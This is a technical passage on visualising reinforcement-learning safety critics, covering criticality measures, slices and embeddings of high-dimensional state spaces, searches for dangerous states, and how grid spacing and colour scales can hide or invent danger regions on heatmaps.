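Even then, they found the Q-based measure more reliable in practice, because a policy may learn to exploit features of the environment to raise its entropy. Their example is action clipping, in which the environment limits actions to a permitted range. If the steering limit is 1, outputs of 2, 5 and 9 all turn the wheel fully. In a state where the car has to turn fully, the policy can spread its outputs over values above 1 and earn the entropy bonus without changing what the car does. The map would then mark a critical state as harmless because the entropy there is high. Q is less affected by this problem because it depends on the results of the actions.

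### One absurd action on an empty road

Every Q-based measure depends on which actions it includes. Spielberg and Azaria give the example of a car on a straight, empty road. Most people would call this state uncritical, but a sudden turn of the wheel could put the car into a wall. If one absurd action is enough to make a state critical, nearly every state in driving is critical, and the map is almost the same colour everywhere.

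How badly this affects a map depends on the measure. Suppose the car has 20 possible actions, of which 19 have Q = 8 and the swerve has Q = −1. Best minus worst is 9, almost the same as in the cliff-maze gap. Best minus average is 0.45 and the variance is 3.8, both far lower than in the gap. Spielberg and Azaria (2022), in *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge that the plain variance might be low in such a case because most actions are harmless.

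In 2019, they proposed giving more weight to plausible actions, perhaps by taking the agent's current behaviour into account. The 2022 paper suggests computing the variance with each action weighted by the probability that the agent takes it. If the driver swerves once in 1,000 steps, the variance on the straight road drops from 3.8 to 0.08.

The same weighting nearly erases the gap. An agent that moves at random 1% of the time and otherwise goes right has a weighted variance of 0.44 there, down from 21.8. An agent that never moves at random has a weighted variance of 0 in every state, so its map is blank even near cliffs. Spielberg and Azaria regard this dependence on the policy as natural. In their example, a position with a chance of a three-point shot is less critical for a novice basketball player, who will probably miss, than for a professional. But someone looking for hazards usually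 wants to know how bad a rare mistake would be, and this weighting reduces the influence of rare actions.

Instead of the agent's habits, the weights could describe the errors the engineer is worried about, such as a motor that turns the wheel a few degrees too far. An error of that size is harmless on the straight road, but in the gap even the smallest move up or down is fatal.

### Continuous actions

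Steering and braking are usually real numbers, so there is no finite list of actions to average over. Huang and colleagues suggest dividing the range into discrete values. For Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, Karino and colleagues drew 1,000 actions uniformly at random from the range. Random sampling scales better, since ten settings for each of six motors already gives a million combinations.

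The range of actions sampled matters as much as the number of samples. A car at 10 m/s with 10.5 metres left can stop in time only if it brakes at about 2.5 m/s² or harder during the next 0.1 seconds. An action scores 1 if the car can still stop afterwards and 0 if it cannot. When the samples cover braking from 0 to 5 m/s², about half of them score 0, so the variance is 0.25 and best minus average is 0.5. If they also cover acceleration of up to 5 m/s², about three quarters score 0, so the variance falls to 0.19 while best minus average rises to 0.75. The car is in the same state in both cases, so a caption should give the range.

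Best minus worst is the measure most sensitive to which actions are sampled. If one action in 1,000 is fatal, a random sample of 1,000 contains no fatal action 37% of the time, so neighbouring cells with the same danger can get opposite colours. Using the same sampled actions in every cell removes these random differences between cells, but the sample may still contain no fatal action.

### Reward scale and step length

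Adding a constant to every action value in a state changes none of these measures. Multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies the differences by 10 and the variance by 100. In the worked example, the variance in the gap is more than 4,000 times that on the open floor, while the standard deviation is 67 times as large. Plotting the standard deviation keeps the units of reward and makes moderate differences easier to see.

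A larger penalty for falling leaves V* unchanged but raises criticality. Increasing the penalty from 1 to 10 raises the variance of the action values in the gap from 21.8 to about 84, and the best action value minus the average from 4.76 to 9.26. Two maps of the same maze are therefore hard to compare if their designers chose different penalties.

Q(s,a) reflects a change of action for one step only, so the shorter the step, the less influence the action has. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) explains that the difference between Q and V shrinks in proportion to the step length, so in the limit Q no longer depends on the action. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes Baird's earlier demonstration that noise and approximation error become a problem for action values when decisions are frequent.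 A criticality map with very short steps may therefore show mostly errors in the network.

Suppose the agent in the maze moves 0.05 units per step instead of 0.5, with γ adjusted so that the discount per unit of distance stays the same. A single move up from the middle of the gap, which is 0.3 units high, no longer reaches the cliff, and the agent can move back, so all four action values lie within about 0.02 of one another. The map would show high criticality only within 0.05 units of a cliff. An agent moving at random in the gap would still soon fall, even though no single step determines whether it does.

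The usual correction is to divide Q − V by the step length. *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (2026) uses a quantity of this kind, the advantage rate, which still depends on the action as the step length approaches zero. The correction works well for a detour on the open floor, where a wasted move lowers the expected return by 0.17 with steps of 0.5 and by about 0.017 with steps of 0.05. Both are 0.34 per unit of distance. It cannot restore the criticality in the middle of the gap, because one short step there is harmless. At a cliff edge it overcorrects, because a fall lowers the return by the same amount however short the step, so the result keeps growing as the step shrinks.

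The gap reappears only when mistakes last for several actions. Grushin and colleagues use simulation to measure what they call true criticality, the expected loss from taking several random actions in a row.

### Criticality for an agent that fails anyway

Q also depends on the policy that takes over after the first action. With the driver who never brakes harder than 2.5 m/s², the car with 10.5 metres left will crash even after 0.1 seconds of full braking. The state therefore has almost no criticality under this driver's own Q, but it is highly critical under the Q of the best possible policy.

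Grushin and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their definition, under which a critical situation scores low if the policy is bad. They considered measuring against an optimal policy, so that criticality would depend only on the environment, but rejected this because finding such a policy can be intractable. On a heatmap, low criticality under the agent's own Q can mean either that no action does harm or that no single action helps. Readers can distinguish the two cases if the agent's failure probability is plotted alongside.

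### Hazards and missed opportunities

A wrong action can have bad consequences without being dangerous. *I Don't Think So* gives the example of a car reaching its highway exit, where staying on the highway means a long detour. The state is important by any of the measures above, but missing the exit doesn't cause a crash.

*HIGHLIGHTS* scores have the same ambiguity in the small Pac-Man game used in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In one version, which penalises eating pills, the states with the largest best-minus-worst difference had Pac-Man right next to food. The paper attributes this to the difference in reward between eating a pill and moving away. In another version, the highest scores were near the ghost, where a wrong move could get Pac-Man eaten. A heatmap of the scores would give both kinds of state the same colour.

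Even in the cliff maze, most of the criticality comes from the goal. The best and worst moves in the gap differ by 9.43, of which 8.43 is the goal reward the agent would lose and only 1 is the penalty for falling. If a fall ended the run without a penalty, the gap would look almost as critical.

A safety critic separates hazards from opportunities because it learns only from failures. One can plot the failure risk of the worst action, maxₐ Q_risk(s,a), alongside that of the safest, minₐ Q_risk(s,a), instead of the spread in reward. With the discounted risk from *Recovery RL* and γ = 0.99, and assuming the agent makes no further mistakes, the worst action at the gap has a risk of 0.99 and the safest has a risk of 0. Both risks are 0 on the open floor, and at the highway exit if the detour is as safe as the planned route. Both are 0.94 for the car 5 metres from the wall. A high worst-action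 risk with a low safest-action risk marks a state in which the agent is safe only if it acts correctly.

Using the worst action again gives the straight road a high value, because a swerve there also has a high risk. The maximum should therefore cover only the errors that the engineer considers plausible. If those are hard to specify, the engineer can instead use the share of actions whose risk exceeds a stated level. With a level of 0.5, this share is one half in the gap and one twentieth on the straight road with 20 actions.

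## Drawing a state space with more than two dimensions

A critic can take any number of state variables, but a flat picture has only two axes. Bipedal Walker, a common test task with a simulated two-legged robot, has 24 state variables. Anyone who maps its state space onto two of them has to decide what to do with the other 22.

### Slices

The simplest option is a slice, which varies two state variables and fixes the rest. Suppose the braking car drives in a yard with a straight wall along one side, and its state consists of two position coordinates and its speed towards the wall. On a map of the yard at a fixed speed, the danger region is a strip along the wall. The strip is as wide as the car's stopping distance, which is 2.5 metres at 5 m/s, 10 metres at 10 m/s and 40 metres at 20 m/s. At zero speed, the map shows no danger region.

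Setting the variables that aren't plotted to zero is convenient, but for moving machines it often removes the hazard. *Vanishing Bias Heuristic-guided Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2023) plots action values for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land on a pad, against horizontal and vertical position. The other six inputs, including both velocities and the tilt, are set to zero. The values peak at the pad, as they should, but the plot only describes a craft that is upright and motionless, so it cannot show how low a falling craft can get before it is too late to brake. The grid also extends below the pad, which the craft can never reach.

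The variables that are not plotted should be fixed at values from situations in which the hazard can arise. A good starting point is a complete state recorded during a near miss, because varying two of its variables gives a slice that passes through at least one real state. A second slice at the most dangerous plausible value, such as the car's top speed, shows how large the danger region can get. Averages of recorded values are less suitable. For example, if a car drives towards the wall at 10 m/s half the time and away from it at 10 m/s the other half, its average velocity is zero, and a slice at that value shows a car that isn't moving towards the wall.

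Slices drawn side by side are easiest to compare if only one hidden variable changes between them and the axes and colours stay the same. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026), for example, draws the safe positions of a quadrotor once for hovering and once for flight at 1 m/s. The fixed values can also be chosen so that the boundary moves by the same amount from one panel to the next. Speeds of 5, 10, 15 and 20 m/s put the car's boundary at 2.5, 10, 22.5 and 40 metres, so the gaps grow, while 10, 14.1, 17.3 and 20 m/s space it evenly at 10, 20, 30 and 40 metres. Without a formula for the boundary, one can add a panel wherever it jumps between neighbouring panels.

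The caption should give the value of every fixed variable. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) does this for a slice with θ = 0, ω = 0 and v = 1.45, and overlays the true safe set. With the overlay, readers can see where a learned boundary extends beyond the true one and marks unsafe states as safe.

A slice is a misleading background for the agent's path because the hidden variables change along the way. A car that starts braking 12 metres from a wall at 10 m/s has slowed to about 4.5 m/s by the time it is 4 metres away. It then needs only 2 more metres to stop, but the 10 m/s slice colours that position red. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) found the opposite error in a vehicle-control task. On one slice, a starting state looked recoverable because arrows showing the vehicle's motion led from it towards a region of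 high value. The critic did not give that state a high value, and the paper explains that recovery also depends on variables outside the slice.

Sometimes a better choice of axes makes extra slices unnecessary. In the yard, the car's position along the wall makes no difference, so a plot of speed against distance contains the whole danger region. To find the variables that matter, one can take a few hundred recorded states, change one variable at a time and measure how much the critic's output changes. This test can miss variables that matter only in combination.

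As dimensions are added, there are soon too many slices to draw. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (2026) uses a 12-dimensional system, which has 66 possible pairs of axes. With three fixed values for each of the other ten variables, every pair has 59,049 slices. A plot can cover more of the space if one axis moves several variables together. *Contract2Reach* (2026) plots a 40-dimensional system with one "publisher" and 39 "subscribers" this way. One axis is the publisher's state, and the other moves a group of subscribers in step while the other subscribers stay fixed.

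Those slices revealed an error that was not apparent from the summary scores. MPC-DeepReach, a comparison method, had the best scores for the volume of state space it classified correctly, yet on some slices it put every state in the same class. The slices show each method at its worst learning rate, so the failure may be less typical than it looks. The error hardly affected the scores because the slices occupy a negligible part of the 40-dimensional space. For the same reason, a few correct slices are weak evidence about the rest of the space.

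### Averages and worst cases

One can also combine the results for many values of the hidden variables in each cell, instead of fixing those variables. The table does this for the yard, using three speeds. The speed columns give the Hamilton–Jacobi safety value in metres. This value is negative if the car cannot stop in time.

| Distance to wall | 5 m/s | 10 m/s | 20 m/s | Share of speeds doomed | Average value | Lowest value |
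|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | −0.5 | −8 | −38 | 1 | −15.5 | −38 |
| 8 m | 5.5 | −2 | −32 | 0.67 | −9.5 | −32 |
| 20 m | 17.5 | 10 | −20 | 0.33 | 2.5 | −20 |
| 50 m | 47.5 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 32.5 | 10 |

At 8 metres, a crash is unavoidable at two of the three speeds, so a map of the average danger would show 0.67. No state has that value, because at any given speed the car either can stop in time or can't. A reader could easily mistake the number for a two-in-three chance of crashing. Averaging the safety values is worse. The average at 20 metres is +2.5, so the map would mark that position as safe even though a car travelling at 20 m/s is certain to crash there.

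An average over speeds is meaningful if each speed is weighted by how often the agent has it at that position. If the car passes the 8-metre line at 5 m/s in 98% of cases and at each of the higher speeds in 1%, the weighted share is 0.02, which is the probability that a car seen at 8 metres is already doomed. *Certified Safety Curation* weights its map this way by averaging over visited states. Such a map combines how dangerous a position is with how carefully the agent behaves there, so it changes when the agent's behaviour changes.

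A worst-case map colours each cell by its most dangerous hidden value. In the yard with these three speeds, everything closer than 40 metres is red. The map shows all the danger the critic has learned at the speeds included, but if the range of hidden values is too wide, the whole map is red. Drawing the best case as well helps show where speed matters. The best-case map is red only within 2.5 metres, so the outcome depends on speed between 2.5 and 40 metres, and the plotter needs slices only for that strip.

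### Impossible inputs

Fixing some inputs and varying others can also produce states that cannot exist. Suppose the car's network receives the distance d, the speed v and the time to contact d/v. At 20 metres and 10 m/s, the time to contact is 2 seconds. If the plotter changes the distance to 5 metres but leaves the time to contact at 2 seconds, the inputs contradict each other, because the correct time is 0.5 seconds. The network still returns a number, and nothing on the heatmap distinguishes it from a valid one.

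The plotter should set the simulator to each plotted position and speed, let it compute the full observation, and pass that observation to the critic. Agents that learn from camera images often receive several successive frames, and the speed appears only in the differences between them. The simulator then also has to produce the frames leading up to the plotted state.

*Recover, Discover, Plan* (2026), in which robots learn skills for recovering from failures, runs each sampled state in a physics simulator for 20 steps and keeps only the states that remain stable. That filter would be too strict for a danger heatmap because it would remove states that are unstable but possible, such as a robot in mid-fall. A plotter should leave a cell blank only if its state breaks the simulator's rules, for example by having two solid objects in the same place.

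A state can also be possible but out of the agent's reach. In *Feature-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning based on State-Transition Models*, Davoodi and Komeili (2021) tested LIME, a general method that explains a prediction by changing the inputs slightly, on a maze with lava. LIME indicated that risk increased to the right of the starting position. There was lava in that direction, but walls blocked the way, and the paper's own method, which follows recorded moves, showed no risk within ten steps. A heatmap may include cells for unreachable states, but a red cell next to the agent doesn't mean the agent is one move from danger.

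### The Racetrack tool

Groß, Klauck and colleagues built a tool that draws four state variables at once and recomputes the derived inputs (*Glyph-Based Visual Analysis of Q-Learning Based Action Policy Ensembles on Racetrack*). Racetrack is a simplified driving game in which positions are grid cells and velocities are whole numbers, so the tool can cover every state up to a speed limit. In a continuous space, the same method could show only a sample of states.

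At each step, the car can change its horizontal and vertical velocity by −1, 0 or +1, which gives nine actions. According to *Tracking the Race Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2020), the car crashes if it lands on a wall or leaves the map, or if the straight line of its move crosses a wall. Besides position and velocity, the network takes as input eight distances to the track boundary and three distance measurements to the nearest goal. Groß and colleagues re-implemented the game so that their tool can calculate these eleven numbers for any state the user selects.

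The user selects positions on the track and chooses velocities from a small grid in the corner of the screen, with zero velocity in the centre. If the user selects one velocity, each track cell contains one symbol, called a glyph, and the picture is an ordinary slice. If the user selects several, each cell contains one smaller glyph for each velocity, arranged as in the grid. A heatmap could copy this layout by dividing each cell into small coloured squares, one for each velocity, but the squares would soon become too small to read.

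The tool has three glyphs:

- The Chosen Action glyph is a drop whose tip and colour show the direction of the highest-rated acceleration. If the car keeps its velocity, the glyph is a black circle.
- The Directional Aggregation glyph averages the nine accelerations, each weighted by its Q-value, which the tool first limits to a fixed range. A long drop means that the network clearly favours one direction.
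- The Q-Glyph shows all nine values. A central ring represents keeping the velocity, and eight spikes represent the accelerations. Spikes point outwards for positive values and inwards for negative ones, and their colour also shows the value.

The Q-Glyph is the safest choice for finding danger. If all nine actions have the same strongly negative value, the weighted accelerations cancel out and the Directional Aggregation glyph becomes a black circle, just as it does when all nine actions are equally good. In the Q-Glyph, all the spikes point inwards when every action has a strongly negative value. A mixture of inward and outward spikes indicates a state where the choice of action matters.

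The choice of velocity matters as much here as for the braking car. A car moving at 5 cells per step and slowing by 1 each step covers another 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 cells before it stops. The examples in the paper's case study mainly use zero velocity, which is suitable for checking whether the car sets off towards the goal but leaves out the fast states in which a crash is already unavoidable.

In the largest speed test, the tool made about 733,000 state evaluations in 3.2 seconds on an eight-core desktop processor, one for each combination of 606 free cells, 121 velocities and ten policies. Computing time is therefore no obstacle with four variables, but with six more variables of 11 values each, the same test would take about 66 days.

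Few newer tools of this kind exist. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists only ten works on visual analysis and calls it the least studied way of explaining policies. *ORCAID* (2026) includes an interactive tool for continuous tasks such as Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The user sets any valid state by hand, and the tool draws the robot and shows a simple formula for the agent's action in that region of the state space. The tool does not show how dangerous the action is, but adding a safety critic's output to the display would be straightforward.

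### Embeddings

An embedding places states with many variables on a plane so that similar states tend to be close together. The two most popular methods are t-SNE and UMAP. Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, applied t-SNE to agents that play Atari games. They recorded 120,000 game states and, for each one, the 512 outputs of the network's last hidden layer. Each state became a dot on the plane, which they could colour by its value or by a feature of the game. In Seaquest, where a submarine can run out of oxygen, states with low oxygen formed separate clusters.

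States that appear close together on these plots produce similar internal outputs in the network, but the agent may still need many steps to get from one to the other. Other embeddings use the state variables instead, so a caption has to identify which data was embedded.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust even short distances. *Ptolemy* (2026), which uses UMAP to map data analyses, treats short distances as reliable and the axes as arbitrary. It allows readers to conclude that distant points are unrelated, but not that one pair is twice as unrelated as another. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) cites earlier experiments on genetic data in which both methods often misrepresented neighbourhoods and clusters. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reports that researchers often misread long distances in published work.

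A danger region has no area on an embedding, because the plot shows only recorded states as dots and the blank space between them does not represent any states. If a cautious car enters the region behind the stopping curve once in a thousand steps, that region appears as a handful of dots, however large it is. *DRtool* (2025) warns that cluster sizes can also be unreliable and that clusters can appear where the data has none. An embedding can also hide the region's boundary. Two cars moving at 10 m/s, one at 9.9 metres and the other at 10.1 metres, have almost identical state variables, so an embedding of those variables would put them side by side, although only one can stop.

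*VISITOR* (Metz, Bykovets and colleagues, 2023) places the states of several agents on one shared UMAP plot and marks the points where the agents' behaviour diverges. For tasks that already have meaningful two-dimensional coordinates, such as navigation, it can use those instead. The paper acknowledges that its embeddings cannot show unexplored parts of the state space. An earlier tool, described in *Why?* (2021), selects the most important states of a continuous space and then arranges its summary of the policy by similarity, so the number of dots in an area depends on the selection rule as well as on the agent. Researchers still use these methods, and *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows both t-SNE and UMAP plots for each of its agents.

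Two of the surfaces in *A Loss Landscape Visualization Framework for Interpreting Reinforcement Learning* (2026) show how well a network performs as its internal weights change. They look like value maps, but their axes don't represent states, so a hollow does not mark a dangerous place for the agent. The framework also plots visited states against the critic's prediction error, which can show where in the state space the critic's estimates are least settled.

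### Graphs of connected states

TDA Mapper summarises complex data as a graph. Nakamura and Shibuya adapted it to reinforcement learning. They divide the range of state values into equal intervals and group states in the same interval into one node if recorded moves connect them. An edge joins two nodes if the agent can move between them. A node's colour shows the average value of its states, and its size shows how many states it contains. In one of their mazes, this reduced 441 states to 19 nodes. They also applied the method to a task with four state variables.

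The graph shows which groups of states lead to one another, but not where a danger region lies or what shape it has. Low value is also an unreliable sign of danger here. In that maze, the goal worth 1,000 had a value of only 1 because the run ended there and no further reward followed, so it had the same cold colour as the worst states. With coarse intervals, an agent about to fall off a cliff can share a node with one circling harmlessly.

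An agent with continuous states almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so separate runs would never connect in the graph unless similar states were merged. Davoodi and Komeili, who use a different kind of graph, merge all states within a chosen radius of a representative state. If the radius is too small, the graph contains no alternative routes, and every state in a run that ended in failure appears certain to lead to failure. If it is too large, safe and dangerous states merge. How to choose Mapper's settings is also an open question, and *Structured Learning on Mapper Representations* (2026) cites research on Mapper's stability and parameter selection.

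### Searching for dangerous states

If no map is feasible, one can search for individual dangerous states. The search needs constraints, because the braking car's safety value is lowest when it is touching the wall at top speed, which is obviously dangerous. Requiring a distance of at least 20 metres gives a more useful result, since danger at that distance begins at about 14 m/s.

Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, searched for images that an agent rates as dangerous. One of their targets is a state in which even the best action has a low value. To make the search smooth, they replace the maximum over the action values qᵢ with

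Σ qᵢe^(βqᵢ) / Σ e^(βqᵢ),

which approaches the maximum as β grows. Another target is a large difference between the best and worst action, which finds critical states.

A search that can change every pixel produces images that get extreme ratings but look nothing like the game. Rupprecht and colleagues therefore trained a generator on 10,000 frames from the agent's own play. It turns 100 numbers into a game image, and the search adjusts only those numbers. Ordinary generators tend to lose small details such as the ball in Pong, so theirs gives more weight to pixels that influence the agent. To test it, they had agents play using only reconstructed images. In Pong, the average score was 14 with the original images, −8 with an ordinary generator and 14 with theirs. In Q\*bert, the average fell from 64 with the original images to 31 with theirs, so their images still lacked something the agent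 needed.

They also trained a driving agent among pedestrians who crossed the road carefully. The generated states that the agent rated lowest included other cars and traffic lights, but none showed the car about to hit a person. They suspected that the agent had not learned this danger, and it ran people over when they put it among distracted pedestrians. The missing images alone would have been weak evidence, because the generator learned from the agent's driving and may have been unable to draw a near-collision with a pedestrian if that driving included none.

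More recent methods search for actual failures instead of low values. *DreamTest* (2026) looks for starting set-ups in which a trained agent fails, using a learned model of the environment to predict which ones are worth trying. It then runs the final agent on those set-ups and counts only the failures that occur in these runs, because failures recorded during training may no longer occur. This also guards against errors in the learned model. *Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that average scores had hidden repeatable failures in such models.

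### Plotting risk along a run

A plot of risk against time for a single run also works with any number of state variables. It shows risk only at states the agent actually visited, so it leaves out the rest of the state space. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives no picture of its policies for a road intersection because they would be difficult to show in a static two-dimensional plot. For two simpler tasks, it draws the paths of ten runs per policy.

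Davoodi and Komeili plot how many steps the agent is from the nearest risky node in their graph. A node is risky if it contains a failure or if all recorded moves from it lead to risky nodes. For Bipedal Walker, they compare three agents with different amounts of training, using only runs without a fall. The distances differ noticeably between the agents, whereas a count of failures would be zero for every run. The plot stops at six steps because searching further takes too much computation, so a value of 6 means "six or more".

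Another image has one column per time step and one row per state variable. Its colours show which changes in the variables would increase the risk. In a Lunar Lander run, the colours reversed for part of the flight when the craft tilted the other way. A single risk curve would not show this reversal.

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) trains a model that could provide another such image. For each state, the model estimates the probability of entering an unsafe state in exactly 1 step, exactly 2 steps, and so on up to a fixed limit. With time on the horizontal axis and steps to failure on the vertical axis, an approaching failure would appear as a diagonal band that reaches the bottom edge when the agent crashes. Adding up the lowest k rows of a column gives the probability of failure within k steps. The model learns from all the agent's past experience, including experience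 from earlier policies, so its estimates may be too high for an agent that has since become more careful.

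## Setting the grid, the colour scale and the danger threshold

The grid spacing, colour scale limits and danger contour level can each make a danger region appear or disappear in a heatmap of the critic, without changing the agent.

### Grid spacing and smoothing

A heatmap usually takes one sample at the centre of each cell. In the cliff maze, cells 0.4 units wide put the rows of samples 0.4 units apart, but the gap between the cliffs is only 0.3 units high. If the grid is positioned at random, there is a one in four chance that the whole gap lies between two rows. The cliffs then look like a solid wall, and a criticality map misses the most critical spot. If a row falls in the gap, the opening on the map is 0.4 units high, a third larger than the real one. Cells 0.1 units wide put about three rows of samples in the gap, but they increase the number of queries from 625 to 10,000.

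Some hazards are wide in one part of the state space and narrow in another. The strip of critical states outside the braking car's stopping curve is as wide as the distance the car covers in one 0.1-second step, which is 1 metre at 10 m/s but 0.2 metres at 2 m/s. With a sample every 0.5 metres, the strip is solid at 10 m/s. Around 2 m/s, more than half the rows have no sample inside it, so the strip breaks up into dots that a reader could mistake for separate hazards. Redrawing the map at half the spacing is a quick check, because any feature that moves or vanishes came from the grid.

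Plotting software often blends the colours between samples, which makes sharp boundaries look gradual. For an agent that makes no mistakes, the failure risk is 1 on a cliff and 0 everywhere else. If one sample lies on open floor and the next lies on a cliff 0.4 units away, linear interpolation colours the midpoint as 0.5, a value that the critic never returned. A contour at 0.3 would lie 0.12 units from the safe sample, wherever the cliff's edge is between the two.

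Averaging neighbouring cells can also change the values at the sampled points. With cells 0.1 units wide, a vertical average over five cells raises the risk in the middle of the gap from 0 to 0.4, because two of the five cells are cliff. Hard-edged cells without averaging avoid both problems. If a ramp remains on a finer grid, it comes from the critic, since neural networks also tend to smooth sudden jumps.

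### Linear and logarithmic scales

The variance of Q in the gap is over 4,000 times that on the open floor. On a linear scale from 0 to 21.8 with 256 shades, each shade covers a range of 0.085. The open floor, at 0.005, therefore gets the same shade as a state with 16 times its variance, and the map shows one bright spot on a dark background. It fairly represents where the most is at stake but hides smaller differences.

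A logarithmic scale shows equal ratios as equal steps in colour. On a scale from 0.001 to 100, the open floor is 14% of the way up and the gap is 87%, so structure appears all over the maze, but much of it may be noise. Suppose the critic's four action values on the open floor have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is small compared with a state value of 7. Those errors alone would produce an average variance of 0.0075, which is more than the true variance there.

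One can find the noise level by training several critics from different random seeds and comparing their values in the same cells. The logarithmic scale should start above that level, with a single colour for everything below. One must also decide how to plot zeros, which have no logarithm. The pocket with cliffs on all four sides has a variance of 0, so some software would leave this doomed state blank.

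### Clamping and excluded cells

Clamping replaces every value beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself. For the Racetrack tool, Groß and colleagues trained their networks with rewards between −100 and 100, and correct Q-values must stay in that range. The networks' positive outputs went only slightly above 100, but the negative ones went below −1,500. Together with domain experts, they decided to clamp the display to the reward range. They kept the full range as an option, for which the tool divides each Q-value by the largest absolute value in the policy or group of policies on display.

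Clamping makes the ordinary values readable. If the largest absolute value is 1,500, the full-range colour scale runs from −1,500 to 1,500, and the difference between a certain crash and reaching the goal takes up less than 7% of it. With clamping, that difference fills the scale.

The drawback of clamping is that −100 and −1,500 look the same. A value of −1,500 is impossible in this game, so it reveals an error in the critic, but the clamped display shows it as an ordinary crash. A heatmap can stay readable and still reveal this kind of error if it clamps the scale but gives impossible values a separate colour. Clamping also makes the spikes in the Q-Glyph look identical if all nine actions have values below −100, but the tool marks the highest-valued action, which the agent picks, with a grid pattern.

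Another option is to leave extreme cells out of the colour scale. *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025) maps learned rewards in Cliff Walking, a grid game with a reward of −100 for entering a cliff and −1 for every move. Some of its maps leave the cliff cells white because their large negative values would hide smaller differences elsewhere. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) ignores the goal state when setting a heatmap's colour range. Leaving out the failure set does little harm, since its location is already known, but the colour for excluded cells must not also represent low risk.

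### One scale per panel or one for all

Heatmaps often appear side by side, for example to compare an agent early and late in training. In this invented example, training cuts the failure risk to a tenth. The last three columns give each cell's position on the colour scale, from 0 (lightest) to 1 (darkest).

| Place | Early risk | Late risk | Early panel, own scale | Late panel, own scale | Late panel, shared scale |
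|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Beside a cliff | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Gap | 0.80 | 0.08 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

With separate colour scales, the two panels are identical and the improvement is invisible. A shared scale shows the improvement but makes the late panel so pale that its remaining pattern is hard to see. The late panel can be printed twice, once on the shared scale and once on its own, with clear labels.

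Separate scales can also hide a decline in criticality. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues found that criticality can fall during training, but a panel scaled to its own maximum would still have a bright spot. Single heatmaps have the same problem. Spielberg and Azaria need criticality to lie between 0 and 1, so they suggest normalising the variance. If this means dividing by the largest variance on the map, every map has a cell with criticality 1, even if no action in the task matters much. A single faulty output of 218 would also reduce the gap from 1 to 0.1. For probabilities, a fixed scale from 0 to 1 avoids these problems, although small risks may need a second map.

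### Choosing the colours

A sequential colour map gets steadily lighter or darker and suits quantities with one dangerous end, such as failure probability. A diverging map has a neutral colour in the middle and a different hue on each side, so its midpoint should mark a meaningful value. It suits the Hamilton–Jacobi safety value, which is zero at the edge of the danger region.

Software often puts the neutral colour halfway between the lowest and highest values. In the yard example, the safety values run from −38 to 47.5 metres, so the neutral colour would be at 4.75 metres. A car able to stop with 2 metres to spare would get a danger colour. Setting the colour scale's limits to −48 and 48 metres moves the neutral colour to zero.

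*Beyond the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Duan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the colour change a viewer perceives at a point is how fast the colours change per unit of value multiplied by how fast the value changes across the picture. In the blue-to-red colour map coolwarm, the colours change fastest near the midpoint, which produces a visible ridge where the data cross zero. This ridge marks the boundary of the danger region on a map of safety values, but on a map of failure probability from 0 to 1 it would emphasise 0.5, which usually has no special meaning. *Ten Simple Rules for Better Figures* adds that a diverging colour map can hide fine detail in a signal that has no natural centre.

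Rainbow maps have a similar problem at several points on the scale. In *The misuse of colour in science communication*, Crameri, Shephard and Heron (2020) note that yellow is the brightest colour in a rainbow and attracts the eye most, but is at neither the end nor the centre of the scale. The greens form a wide band with little contrast. On a risk map, a moderate risk would therefore stand out most, while real differences within the green band would be hard to see. Crameri and colleagues put the visual error from such maps at more than 7% of the displayed range, or 0.07 on a probability scale from 0 to 1. They also advise against pairing red and green of similar lightness, an obvious choice for danger and safety, because about 8% of men and 0.5% of women have a colour-vision deficiency.

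Results from later experiments are more mixed. Reda, in *Rainbow Colormaps*, showed people six plots and asked which one didn't belong. Four came from the same model, one differed in its overall pattern, and one differed in small oval details. When people picked an odd plot, they chose the one with the different overall pattern 87.2% of the time with a rainbow map, 59.6% with viridis (a sequential map with several hues) and 50.2% with shades of blue. The rainbow map drew attention to the overall pattern and away from local details. People also found one of the odd plots more often with the more colourful maps.

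These results favour a less colourful map for finding local details such as the gap in the maze and the thin strip beside the stopping curve, but plain grey is a poor choice. *The Truth, the Whole Truth, and Nothing but the Truth* (2026) scores colour maps by how accurately a simulated reader could recover the values from the legend, and grey did badly because similar shades are hard to tell apart. In *Science in a Blink*, Mateevitsi, Papka and Reda (2024) showed 150 people pairs of maps for 1.5 seconds and asked which had the higher average or the greater variation. Viridis and a blue-red map beat grey on both tasks, while a rainbow map beat grey only on variation. Many people judged the average by how much of the peak colour they saw. Mateevitsi and colleagues therefore suspect that a few prominent peaks could make a map's average look too high, which would make an agent with a few bright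 red cells look more dangerous overall than it is.

Viridis is a sensible default for risk because it has several hues but still gets steadily lighter. A second, more colourful map can help readers see the overall layout. In another of Reda's experiments, people could switch between a blue map and a blue-orange one. Frequent switchers found the odd plot 63.7% of the time, compared with 38.3% for people who rarely or never switched. Participants chose whether to switch, and the frequent switchers also spent longer on each task, so switching may not explain the whole difference.

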